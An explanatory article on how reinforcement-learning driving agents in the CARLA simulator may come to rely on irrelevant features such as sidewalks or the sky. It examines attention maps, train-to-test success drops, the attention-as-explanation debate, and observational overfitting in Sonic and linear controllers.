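# Overfitting to non-vehicle objects in reinforcement-learning driving agents

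## How a driving agent learns from reward, and what it can learn by mistake

A driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the outcome of its driving, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Overfitting means learning something that holds in the training data but fails outside it. A driving agent overfits to non-vehicle objects when it uses the sidewalk, the sky or another feature of the training town to decide when to go, although only the traffic determines when it should. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the phrase for agents that often turned left safely in one simulated town but did so much less often in another.

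### A left turn as a learning problem

In a scenario built by Zhuang and colleagues, a car waits at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. The oncoming cars travel at 3 to 5 metres per second and do not give way. A separate controller steers the car, so the agent decides only how hard to accelerate or brake.

At each time step t, the agent receives an observation, oₜ, which here is the three latest camera frames, because a single frame would not show which way the other cars are moving. The agent then chooses an action, aₜ, a number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). The simulator advances one step and returns a reward, rₜ, which is 100 for reaching the goal point, −100 for a collision, and −1 for standing still. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In all modern work of this kind, the policy is a neural network, and training changes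 its internal numbers.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhuang and colleagues set it to 0.95. Some invented timings show how this affects the waiting car's return. If the car pulls out at once and reaches the goal 20 steps later, the return is 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36. If it pulls out at once and hits another car after 10 steps, the return is about −60. If it waits 10 steps and then crosses safely in 20, the idling penalty and the delayed reward bring the return to about 13. Going at once therefore has a higher expected return than a safe wait only when the chance of getting across exceeds roughly 77%. To do well, the policy must distinguish good moments from bad ones, but the reward does not specify which cues it should use.

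Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a common training arrangement called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network, V, that estimates the return to be expected from a given observation. After each step the algorithm computes

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

which is positive when things went better than the critic predicted. The actor then shifts towards the action it took, or away from it if δₜ is negative. But δₜ is one number for the whole image, and it carries no information about which part of the image made the action right. If the car pulled out while a gap was open and the sidewalk happened to fill the lower left corner, the update can strengthen the link from either one to "accelerate". Only episodes in which gap and sidewalk come apart can separate them, and one training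 town may supply few of those.

Behaviour cloning trains the policy without reward to copy recorded human actions, typically by minimising the squared difference between the network's action and the driver's. This is quicker than reinforcement learning because every frame comes with the right answer, but the network sees only situations that the driver got into and may not be able to recover from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes those mistakes and is penalised for them, but it needs far more practice. The two methods can also be combined, as in the "behaviour cloning" agent of Zhuang and colleagues, which first copied human drivers and then continued training on reward. Copying does not prevent the agent from learning the wrong cue, because a recorded action, like a reward, does not show what the driver was looking at.

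### What the agent receives

The most direct input is an ordinary colour image from a camera behind the windscreen. It contains everything a driver might use, along with much else, such as paintwork, shadows and the texture of the asphalt.

A segmentation image replaces each pixel's colour with a class label. Most of this research uses the CARLA simulator, whose *Sensors reference* lists 29 labels, including road (1), sidewalk (2), sky (11) and car (14). Red and blue cars get the same label, as do evening and noon skies, so an agent trained on these images can't overfit to colour or light. It can still overfit to shape and position, because the images preserve details such as the outline of the sidewalk and how much of the picture the sky fills.

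Some agents receive a list of numbers instead of an image, such as their own speed and heading, the distance and relative speed of nearby vehicles, and perhaps the offset from the lane centre. Delavari and colleagues found lists ranging from four numbers to more than twenty. An agent with such a list cannot react to the sky, which is not in its input, but it may still learn to rely on something else irrelevant. Several of the systems they reviewed include the car's absolute map position, which lets an agent trained in a single town recognise specific places. Many others avoid this by measuring everything relative to the car. The bird's-eye view, a drawn map of the surroundings seen from above, falls between images and lists.

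### CARLA and its towns

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on a commercial game engine (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). It renders streets, moves the other cars and pedestrians, and reports collisions, all of which a reward function needs. It can also give the agent perfect segmentation images, so experimenters can eliminate perception errors. The first release had two maps, Town 1 for training (2.9 km of road) and Town 2 for testing (1.4 km). That split started the custom of measuring generalisation with a held-out town, a map the agent sees only at test time.

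More towns followed. The descriptions in CARLA's *Maps and navigation* show how much can change between one number and the next:

| Town | Character |
|---|---|
| 1 | Small and simple, with a river and several bridges |
| 2 | Small and simple, part residential and part commercial |
| 3 | Larger and urban, with a roundabout and big junctions |
| 4 | Mountain town with a figure-of-eight highway |
| 5 | Square grid with cross junctions, a bridge and several lanes each way |
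| 6 | Long multi-lane highways with many entrances and exits |
| 7 | Rural, with narrow roads and hardly any traffic lights |
| 10 | Downtown, with skyscrapers and a promenade by the sea |

The project keeps Towns 8 and 9 secret for a public driving competition. Delavari and colleagues note that most published reinforcement-learning work uses only Towns 1 and 2, and that policies trained in a single town often fail in a new one. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, MattRoweEAIF (2025) announced that the simulator now supports left-hand traffic, where right turns cross the path of oncoming cars, and includes a tool that uses a text prompt to change the weather, light or architecture in simulated footage.

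### The train-to-test drop

The usual measure of failure to generalise is the train-to-test drop:

drop = success rate in the training scenes − success rate in unseen scenes

in percentage points. For the left turn, success means reaching the goal without a collision. In the first CARLA experiments, the reinforcement-learning agent of Dosovitskiy and colleagues completed 89% of straight drives in Town 1 and 74% in Town 2, a drop of 15 points. On the hardest task, navigation among cars and pedestrians, it went from 7% to 2%. That is a drop of only 5 points, yet the agent lost more than two thirds of what little success it had. A drop means little without the training score beside it.

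Recently reported success rates in unseen towns vary widely. *CORAL* (2026) describes a policy that senses its surroundings by laser ranging. Trained in Town 5, it succeeded 99% of the time there, at least 93% of the time in four unseen towns, and 68% of the time in the worst of the eight towns tested. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three agents trained in Town 2 averaged between 5.8% and 14.3% success across four unseen towns. The agent with the lowest average also had the gentlest collisions there, at about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the other two. Success rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts cautious and reckless failures equally.

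A drop in performance can have several causes. The new scene may have different textures, buildings or lighting. The road layout may differ, with wider lanes or another type of junction. The other drivers may be faster, more numerous or behave differently. The policy may also rely on irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the right action in training but no longer do.

The evidence only partly separates the effects of appearance and layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested new weather and a new town separately. On the navigation task without traffic, their imitation-trained agent succeeded 86% of the time in training conditions, 84% in new weather and 40% in the new town. They attributed the difference to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. However, the new town also had its own textures and 3D models, so it changed appearance as well as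 layout. Their reinforcement-learning agent's success rate fell under both changes, from 14% in training conditions to 2% in new weather and 3% in the new town.

Later designs hold more conditions fixed. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) keeps weather and traffic settings constant so that changing the town tests mainly the effect of road layout. The benchmark *Fail2Drive* (2026) goes further and pairs each route that has a visual, geometric or behavioural alteration with an unaltered route at the same place and with the same traffic situation. Any difference in results within a pair therefore comes from the alteration rather than the location.

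Reliance on irrelevant features is a property of the policy, whereas the other causes (appearance, layout and traffic) are properties of the scene. The two kinds of cause interact. A left-turning agent that has correctly learned to watch oncoming cars may still crash in a town with wider roads, because crossing takes longer than it did in training. A second agent, which pulls out when the sidewalk reaches a certain place in the image, crashes because the new sidewalk lies elsewhere. Both agents show the same drop in performance after the same change of layout, but only the second has overfitted to a non-vehicle object. Zhuang and colleagues trained their left-turn agents in Town 1 and tested them in Town 5, and they list new road structures and traffic conditions among the differences. They also list bridges as new, but Town 1 has bridges, so this can only be true of the particular junctions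 they trained on.

### Relevance depends on the task

Whether an object is relevant depends on the scene. A practical test is to change one feature, keep the rest of the scene fixed, and check whether the best action changes.

The edge of the road easily passes this test for a car that has to keep its lane. The hand-written planner in the first CARLA study steered toward points placed at a fixed distance from the road's right edge. The same study's reward function subtracted points whenever the car overlapped the sidewalk, so an agent that ignored the sidewalk would have earned less reward. Zhuang and colleagues gave their agent two extra side cameras because, in other scenarios of theirs, pedestrians step out from the sidewalk between parked vehicles.

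The left turn is different because another controller steers. Whether a gap is safe depends on how far away the oncoming cars are, how fast they travel, and how long the agent's own car needs to cross. Moving the kerb on the far corner by a metre would not change the right moment to go if the traffic stayed the same. The agent can use the sidewalk to tell how far into the junction it has got, which affects how long the rest of the crossing will take, but the sidewalk doesn't help it judge the gap in traffic. An agent that uses the sidewalk to judge the gap has learned a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training scenes and fails elsewhere.

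### Attention weights and saliency maps

To find out which cue an agent uses, researchers often look at attention. An attention layer is a part of a neural network that combines information from different places in the input, with weights it computes afresh for each image. In the left-turn policy of Zhuang and colleagues, earlier layers first condense the frames into a grid of patches, one for every 16 × 16 pixels, and describe each patch by a list of numbers. From each description the attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. Stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, they give the output

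softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key, the division by √d keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the machine attention.

Suppose d = 4 and three patches show an oncoming car, sidewalk and sky. One query's scores against the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Let each value be a single number, −1 for the car, 0.5 for the sidewalk and 0 for the sky. The output is then 0.67 × (−1) + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0, about −0.54, which later layers might turn into braking.

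The attention map suggests that this agent uses the car's patch, and in this case it does. If the car's value were 0 instead of −1, the patch would add nothing to the output, but the attention weights, and therefore the map, would be the same. The weights also apply to patches that earlier layers have already processed, so a patch labelled "sidewalk" may carry some information about a car next to it.

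A saliency map is computed from outside the network and measures how strongly each region of the image affects the output. One way to make one is to cover a region, run the network again and record how much the action changes. This measures influence more directly than a weight does, but it is slow. Zhuang and colleagues cite a version that needs 256 runs to explain one small image from a video game. They also object that such after-the-fact explanations are approximations and may miss important parts of the decision. Covering a region also produces an image unlike any in training, so the network may be reacting to the patch that hides the sidewalk more than to the sidewalk's absence.

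Neither kind of map shows why the agent succeeded less often in a new town. An agent may attend to the sidewalk but fail because the roads are wider. To test whether the sidewalk is the cause, an experimenter would have to change it while keeping the cars and road the same, then count how many turns still succeed.

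## Left turns and car following: agents that watched the sidewalk and the sky

The evidence that driving agents overfit to non-vehicle objects comes from two tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built in CARLA. In the first, the agent turns left across oncoming traffic. This is a standard problem for driving software, and CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* includes it among ten test situations taken from a US road-safety agency's catalogue of pre-crash situations. In the second, the agent follows a car that travels at up to 8 metres per second and may brake abruptly, and it has to avoid a collision without dropping too far back. Many of the volunteers who drove both tasks in a virtual-reality headset found car following harder.

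### Two tasks and four towns

In both the left turn and car following, the agent controls only the throttle and brake, and it receives the three latest frames as segmentation images. The camera faces forward in car following and 30 degrees to the left in the turn.

The car-following reward has the same terms as the left turn for reaching the goal, colliding and standing still. It adds a term for the time gap T, which is the distance to the lead car divided by the agent's own speed:

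- T, if T is between 1 and 2 seconds
- −1/T, if T is below 1 second
- −T, if T is above 2 seconds

The term never goes below −10, and the best gap is exactly 2 seconds. But a car at rest has an infinite time gap, so an agent that has stopped safely behind a stationary lead car loses 10 points at every step. With the discount factor of 0.95, 14 such steps lose as many points as a collision. This alone could make an agent do badly at car following, wherever its attention lies. The printed formula for the idle term also multiplies the penalty of −1 by a weight of −1, which would turn it into a bonus. The text describes it as a negative reward, so the sign is probably a mistake.

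The learning algorithm was TD3, an actor-critic method. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* lists it among the state-of-the-art algorithms that have worked in complex urban driving and high-speed drifting. TD3's critic scores an observation together with a proposed action, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher scores. The actor tends to exploit any action that the critic overrates, so TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower score. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the critics' estimates can settle between actor updates. A buffer held up to 38,400 past steps, and each update drew 16 of them at random.

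Both the unguided agent, which learned from reward alone, and the cloned agent, which first copied human drivers, showed the failure. Zhuang and colleagues trained five agents of each kind with different random seeds. They compared both kinds with a gaze-guided agent, whose attention they steered towards where human drivers look.

The unguided agent's only help was a second network output, trained to predict the time to collision with the nearest vehicle. That time is hard to predict without information about the cars, so the network either encoded some of that information or learned the prediction task badly.

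The left-turn agents moved from Town 1 to Town 5, and the car-following agents from rural Town 7 to Town 4 with its highway.

| Task | Agent | Success in training town | Success in unseen town | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Unguided | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.36 | 38 |
| Left turn | Cloned | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 50 |
| Car following | Unguided | 0.35 ± 0.43 | 0.18 ± 0.36 | 17 |
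| Car following | Cloned | 0.69 ± 0.36 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 23 |

Copying human drivers gave the cloned agent a faster start in training, but in the left turn its success fell furthest. The unguided agent succeeded at car following only 35% of the time in its own training town, so "overfitting" is an odd word for its result, because it had not learned the task reliably.

### What the spreads measure

Zhuang and colleagues do not define the figure after the ±, but three of their car-following results narrow it down. These are 0.18 ± 0.36 for the unguided agent in Town 4, 0.17 ± 0.34 for the same agent on noisier images, and 0.14 ± 0.28 for a version of the gaze-guided agent that received one frame instead of three. Each spread is exactly twice its mean. Suppose that one agent out of five succeeds at a rate x and the other four never succeed. The mean is x/5, and the standard deviation (dividing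 by five) is

√(x²/5 − x²/25) = 2x/5

which is again twice the mean. Since success rates can't be negative, no other set of five rates has exactly this ratio. The ± is therefore most likely the standard deviation across the five seeds. One printed value does not quite fit: the gaze-guided agent's 0.62 ± 0.48 in Town 4, where five rates between 0 and 1 could have a standard deviation of at most 0.47.

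The unguided agents' 18% average success rate in Town 4 may come from one agent that succeeded about 90% of the time and four that never did. Their success rate of 0.35 ± 0.43 in Town 7 would fit two agents that usually succeeded and three that almost never did. The whole 17-point drop could then come from a single agent that worked in Town 7 and failed in Town 4.

The printed numbers allow a rough significance check with Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the scores. For the cloned agent's left turn, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 18 to 82 points. If the change of town made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.007). For the unguided agent's left turn, the interval runs from −12 to 88 points and p is about 0.12, which is only suggestive. The car-following drops could easily be due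 to chance, with p about 0.4 for the cloned agent and 0.6 for the unguided one.

These figures treat the scores from the two towns as if they came from different agents, but the same five networks drove in both. A paired test would compare each agent with itself, but it needs the individual scores, which Zhuang and colleagues do not report. Depending on how the scores pair up across towns, a paired test of the unguided left-turn drop could give a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.25. A paired test would not make the unguided car-following drop statistically significant. If one agent accounts for that entire drop, the paired p-value is about 0.37.

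The cloned agent's collapse in the left turn is well established, and the unguided agent's is probable. This uncertainty matters because the best-known image of an agent attending to the sidewalk comes from the unguided agent.

### What the attention maps contained

The picture shows a left turn in Town 1, the training town. Both the unguided and gaze-guided agents complete the turn, but the gaze-guided agent attends to the oncoming vehicle while the unguided agent attends to the sidewalk. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the unguided agent wrongly based its action on the sidewalk, and they cite its 38-point drop as support. In the caption, they write that the unguided and cloned agents both "overfit on the non-vehicle objects".

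In car following, the cloned agent attended to the lead car but also to scattered parts of the background. It attended less to cars and more to the sky than a model of human drivers' attention did. The unguided agent often attended to the ground.

To go beyond single images, Zhuang and colleagues computed each object class's share of attention, keeping only regions where attention exceeded 0.1 and matching them with the class labels. In the left turn, cars received 14.6% of the cloned agent's attention, compared with 22.0% for the human-attention model and 33.5% for the gaze-guided agent.

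A share like this is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the paper gives none. If cars fill 5% of a typical left-turn image, then 14.6% is about three times what randomly scattered attention would produce. If the sky fills a third of the image, any agent with diffuse attention will place a large share of it there. The threshold also distorts the shares, because a patch just above 0.1 counts as much as one with far more weight.

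Their other measure, spatial entropy, describes how evenly attention spreads over the image, whatever the objects are. They divided each map into a 4 × 4 grid and applied Shannon's formula,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of attention in cell i. Their values all lie just below 1, which suggests that they divided by the maximum, log 16, so that 1 would mean a perfectly even spread.

| | Left turn | Car following |
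|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Cloned agent | 0.945 | 0.928 |
| Human-attention model | 0.872 | 0.923 |

On that scale, 16 raised to the power H gives the number of equally weighted cells that would produce the same entropy. That number is about 14.5 of the 16 cells for the unguided agent in the left turn, and about 11 for the human-attention model. On average, the unguided agent's attention was spread almost evenly over the image rather than concentrated on the sidewalk, at least at this coarse scale, so the frame with the sidewalk may not be typical.

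For the side-by-side maps in the unseen towns, Zhuang and colleagues held the throttle at 0.6 and ignored the network's output, so that every agent received the same frames. This makes the comparison fair, but the car drives into situations a working agent would have avoided. The car-following sequence, for example, ends with the car hitting the lead car.

In the left turn, the cloned agent's attention maps were closer to the human-attention model than the unguided agent's (a correlation of 0.21 against 0.18) and somewhat more concentrated, yet it succeeded less often in Town 5 (23% against 33%). If poor attention caused the drops, the unguided agent should have had the larger one. With five seeds the reversal could be noise, but the result still doesn't support that explanation.

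Zhuang and colleagues found one link between attention and performance. Across the 15 left-turn agents (five of each kind), those with more human-like attention tended to earn higher reward, and the correlation accounted for 38% of the variance (p ≈ 0.015). In car following it accounted for 13% and was not significant. Pooling the three kinds of agent weakens the left-turn result, because the gaze-guided agents were high on both measures. The same correlation would appear if guidance improved driving in some other way, such as by speeding up learning.

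### What else changed between the towns

Texture and colour can't have caused the drops, because the segmentation input contains neither, but new classes could have. Zhuang and colleagues fed in one number per pixel, apparently the class number, so a class absent from training would reach the network as a new number. Nothing in training determines how the network responds to that number, and it might treat a bridge as something halfway between two classes it was trained on.

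They also replaced the simulator's perfect labels with the output of SegFormer, a segmentation network trained on photographs of real streets, which has no class for bridges. If unfamiliar bridge pixels had been the main problem, removing them should have helped. But the cloned agent's left-turn success was 26%, close to its earlier 23%, and the unguided agent's fell from 33% to 14%. This is weak evidence, because SegFormer also makes mistakes and its labels leave out the road markings that the agents had trained with, so these new errors may have hidden any benefit.

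The change to labels removes none of the differences in road width and traffic. An oncoming car 20 metres away, travelling at 5 metres per second, arrives in 4 seconds. An agent that needs 3.5 seconds to clear a narrow junction can go, but the same agent will collide at a junction that takes 4.5 seconds to cross, even if it judges the approaching car perfectly. In car following, moving from a narrow rural road to a highway adds lanes, and cars in those lanes have the same label as the lead car.

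The agents' behaviour suggests another explanation that has little to do with where they looked. In car following, the unguided agent applied the throttle most of the time, and the cloned agent tended to use the highest throttle. Zhuang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the left turn, though there the unguided agent acted somewhat more like the gaze-guided one. An agent that habitually accelerates early may get through a small junction safely but crash in a larger one.

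The best evidence on the other side is the gaze-guided agent, which lost only 6 points in the left turn between the same two towns, so Town 5 is evidently not too hard for this network with this input. Something about the training made the difference, and Zhuang and colleagues set out to change the agent's attention. This doesn't show that the other agents relied on the sidewalk in particular.

### Whether attention explains a decision

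Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether a model that attends to something, such as the sidewalk, also acts on it. The dispute began among researchers who work on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights must meet two conditions to count as explanations: the words with the most attention should also matter most by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

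Neither condition held reliably. Jain and Wallace used networks that read a text in both directions before attention combines the results. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.4, where 1 is full agreement. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was around 0.1. For one negative film review, the trained network gave the word "waste" much of the attention weight. Jain and Wallace constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same.

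Agreement was much better in simpler networks that process each word separately, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. A likely reason is that when a network reads the whole sentence, its entry for each word also contains information about the others, so attention to that entry need not mean reliance on that word. The driving policy probably lies between these extremes. Its first layers mix neighbouring pixels, but there are few such layers, so the entry for a patch of sidewalk is unlikely to contain much information about a car across the junction.

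Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from substituted weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards, separately for each sentence, do not belong to any trained network. They also objected to the demand that an explanation be unique, since attention may offer one explanation of an output even if others exist.

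They proposed tests instead of giving a general verdict. One test freezes attention at equal weights and measures how much the score drops. On a set of news articles the score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention was unnecessary there and could explain little. On medical records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same network from several random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. They also transplanted learned weights into a simpler network. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 with the transplanted weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to attend elsewhere while making the same predictions, so the learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

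*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The correlations therefore do not carry over directly to a driving policy, but the tests can still be used on one. Equal weights would be an especially good test of the unguided agent, because its attention was already nearly even. If it still completed 71% of its turns in Town 1 with its attention weights fixed at equal values, the attention map with the sidewalk would reveal almost nothing about how it drives.

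Saliency maps, including attention maps, have a poor record in reinforcement learning. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that relied on these maps. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. The researchers then tested some typical claims by changing the state of a video game and letting the game redraw the screen.

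In the game Amidar, where the player traverses a maze and avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, so the agent did depend on an irrelevant number. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course in every condition, so the saliency maps alone could not show which change was harmful.

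In Breakout, saliency gathered around the gap that a player makes in the wall of bricks, and observers had taken this as a sign that the agent aims for the gap. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the gap sideways, the saliency depended heavily on location and did not follow the gap as expected if the agent were aiming for it. Saliency on a sidewalk could be misread in the same way if the sidewalk always occupies the same corner of the training images, because the agent might still attend to that corner if something else were there.

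How much attention a model gives to something does not always predict its performance. In a language-model experiment, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. The share of attention on the forbidden word was nearly the same in both, at 0.012 in the successes and 0.011 in the failures. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues found that three driving agents gave between 7% and 34% of their attention to the planned route, although their accuracies were all between 96.7% and 97.4%.

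Researchers still infer causes from attention maps. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) show a behaviour-cloned agent that attends to the traffic lights at the side when it is about to turn left. They call this "a clear sign of causal confusion", meaning that the agent has mistaken something that accompanies the right action for the reason behind it. They may well be right, but *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) is more cautious. It recommends extreme care with attention patterns, though it allows that they can help to diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong data. On that view, attention to the sidewalk is a good reason to suspect that the agent relies on it, and the next step is to test this with an experiment.

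### Masking the sidewalk

Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim of this kind state what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. For the left turn, the claim might be that the sidewalk is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain position of the kerb and accelerates when the kerb reaches it. If this is true, changing the sidewalk but not the traffic will make the agent accelerate at the wrong time.

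Segmentation images make a first version of the test easy to run. An experimenter would return the five unguided agents to Town 1, overwrite every sidewalk pixel with the number for another ground surface, and repeat the same turns against the same traffic. The test also needs two comparisons. One overwrites an equal area elsewhere in the image, since any change might disrupt the network. The other removes the oncoming cars from the image but leaves them on the road. If success collapses without the sidewalk and hardly changes without the cars, the agent was relying on the sidewalk to drive. If success collapses only without the cars, the attention map was misleading.

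Zhuang and colleagues report no test of this kind for the sidewalk or the sky. Their only evidence that the agents acted on either is the maps and the drop in success, and the drop is what reliance on the sidewalk is supposed to explain.

Overwriting pixels has the same weakness as covering regions to make a saliency map, because the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by changing the game instead of the picture. The equivalent here is to change the map, for example by moving the outer edge of the sidewalk or making the sidewalk narrower, and let the simulator render the result. The change has to be small, because shifting the kerb inwards would also narrow the road, which shortens the crossing and alters the right moment to go.

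A clear result in Town 1 would show that the agents rely on the sidewalk, but not that this reliance causes their failures in Town 5. To test that, an experimenter would have to give a Town 5 junction the training junction's sidewalks without changing its road width or traffic. If the unguided agents' success rate then rose from 33% back towards 71%, the sidewalk would explain the drop. If it stayed at 33%, the cause would be the road, the traffic or how the agents use the throttle.

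## A game timer and a linear controller: why irrelevant features are learned

Zhuang and colleagues did not report what happens when the sidewalk is hidden, but Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran a comparable experiment with a video game. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to play *Sonic the Hedgehog*, covered an irrelevant part of the screen, and compared the agents' results on new levels. They then used a much simpler system, a linear controller, to work out why learning from reward can lead agents to rely on irrelevant features. They call this observational overfitting, meaning overfitting to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works.

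### The timer in Sonic

In Sonic, a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, and the agent earned reward for the distance it covered. Song and colleagues trained the agent on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000, then tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures, none of which determines when Sonic should jump.

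An agent that saw only the scoreboard also reached 5,000 in training. The scoreboard is therefore enough to memorize the training levels, although this doesn't show that an agent with the whole screen memorizes them that way. Song and colleagues also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small image-processing network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. These gains are about two and three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

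This is better evidence than a saliency map because the experimenters changed the input and measured the result. The rectangle was there from the start of training, so the agents were familiar with it. But the effect is small. If training and test rewards are on the same scale, covering the scoreboard closed only 2 to 3% of the gap between them. The scales may differ because test runs began from set positions within each level. The clouds and textures were still on the screen, and the new levels had layouts the agents had never practised, so either could account for much of the remaining gap.

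### How irrelevant features come to track progress

The camera in Sonic follows the character, so the background slides left as he runs right, and the position of a cloud shows how far he has come. The timer also tracks progress if the level unfolds the same way every time and the agent plays it the same way, because each reading then comes at the same place. If the agent always reaches the edge of a pit at 12 seconds, it gets the same reward whether it learns to jump at that time or at the sight of the pit.

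The sidewalk moves through the camera image as the car drives, much as the timer changes during a game, but it stays still while the car waits. It can therefore help an agent time a left turn only if the car creeps forward. The left-turn agents had a reason to creep because they lost reward by standing still. If the oncoming cars also arrived on a similar schedule in each episode, the sidewalk's position in the image would indicate when to turn.

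Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, cite the timer as one case of a general problem they call policy confounding. An agent's policy determines which situations it gets into, so the policy can create a correlation that would not exist if the agent behaved differently. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can choose the goal from its location alone and no longer needs to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other, and it could no longer choose the right goal.

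The agents that failed used PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience. Their return in the icy maze rose early in training and fell once they had settled on fixed paths. DQN, which also replays experience from older policies, did well in both versions with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse with one of 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another. The left-turn agents' buffer was between these two sizes, but their task is too different for a direct comparison.

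How the algorithm uses each experience also matters. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a corridor where the agent must pick up a key before it opens the door at the end. An agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the door, and one that follows a good policy has it 99.9% of the time. If each update is proportional to the return, nearly every update at the door reinforces going right, and the agent can learn to ignore whether it has the key.

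The alternative is to train on the advantage, which is the return minus the return the critic predicted (actor-critic training estimates it with δₜ). For an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time, and whose critic receives only the location, going right with the key has an advantage of 0.006. Going right without the key has an advantage of −0.994, so each rare counterexample has over 150 times as much weight in training as a success. In three small mazes, agents trained on advantages coped with altered versions, while agents trained on raw returns did poorly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO software does, removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusion about larger tasks.

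### An observation in two parts

Song and colleagues describe the problem with a formula for what the agent observes in level i:

oᵢ = h(f(s), gᵢ(s))

Here, s is the underlying state, such as the positions of everything in the game. The function f turns the state into features that look the same in every level, such as Sonic and his enemies. gᵢ produces the features that change with the level, such as clouds and textures, and h combines the two into one observation. The rules, the reward and how the state evolves are the same in all levels, so if a policy does worse in a new level, the cause must be gᵢ.

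The generalisation gap is

gap = average reward over the training levels − expected reward over all levels

which is the train-to-test drop with reward in place of success rate. A policy that ignores gᵢ earns the same in every level, so its gap is zero.

The irrelevant part depends on the state, so it is not random noise. Within one level it may contain as much information as f(s), but the next level encodes that information differently. The sidewalk could be such a feature in a left turn only if its position in the training town carried information about when to go. A held-out town also fits this scheme imperfectly, because the roads and traffic change along with the scenery.

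### A linear controller with many right answers

To see what training does with the two parts, Song and colleagues turned to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of numbers that the controller should bring to zero. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action,

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ

and the cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action. The best action is always a fixed matrix P times the state, a = Ps.

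The controller doesn't receive the state itself. It receives Fs, a list of 100 numbers, and Gs, a list of 1,000. The matrices F and G recode the state without losing any information. F is the same in every level, and each level has its own random G. The controller computes its action with two matrices of weights, M and N:

a = MFs + NGs

Within a single level, either term alone can produce the best action, and so can any mixture of the two, such as 30% from the first and 70% from the second. All of these controllers take the same actions and have the same cost, so nothing in the training level favours one over another. In a new level, G changes and the second term produces a more or less random action, so only a controller with N = 0 works in every level.

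The controller learns whichever of these solutions gradient descent reaches. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The cost depends on the weights only through the sum MF + NG, so by the chain rule each step adds UFᵀ to M and UGᵀ to N, with the same matrix U in both. If M and N start at zero, MF and NG always contribute equally, and training stops when each supplies half of the correct action. U is then zero, so further steps do not return N to zero.

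Nonzero starting weights add a second error. Each training step changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training level's observations. With 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant numbers, at least 1,000 of the 1,100 directions never occur. The random starting weights in those directions have no effect in training, so training never removes them, but they affect the action in a new level.

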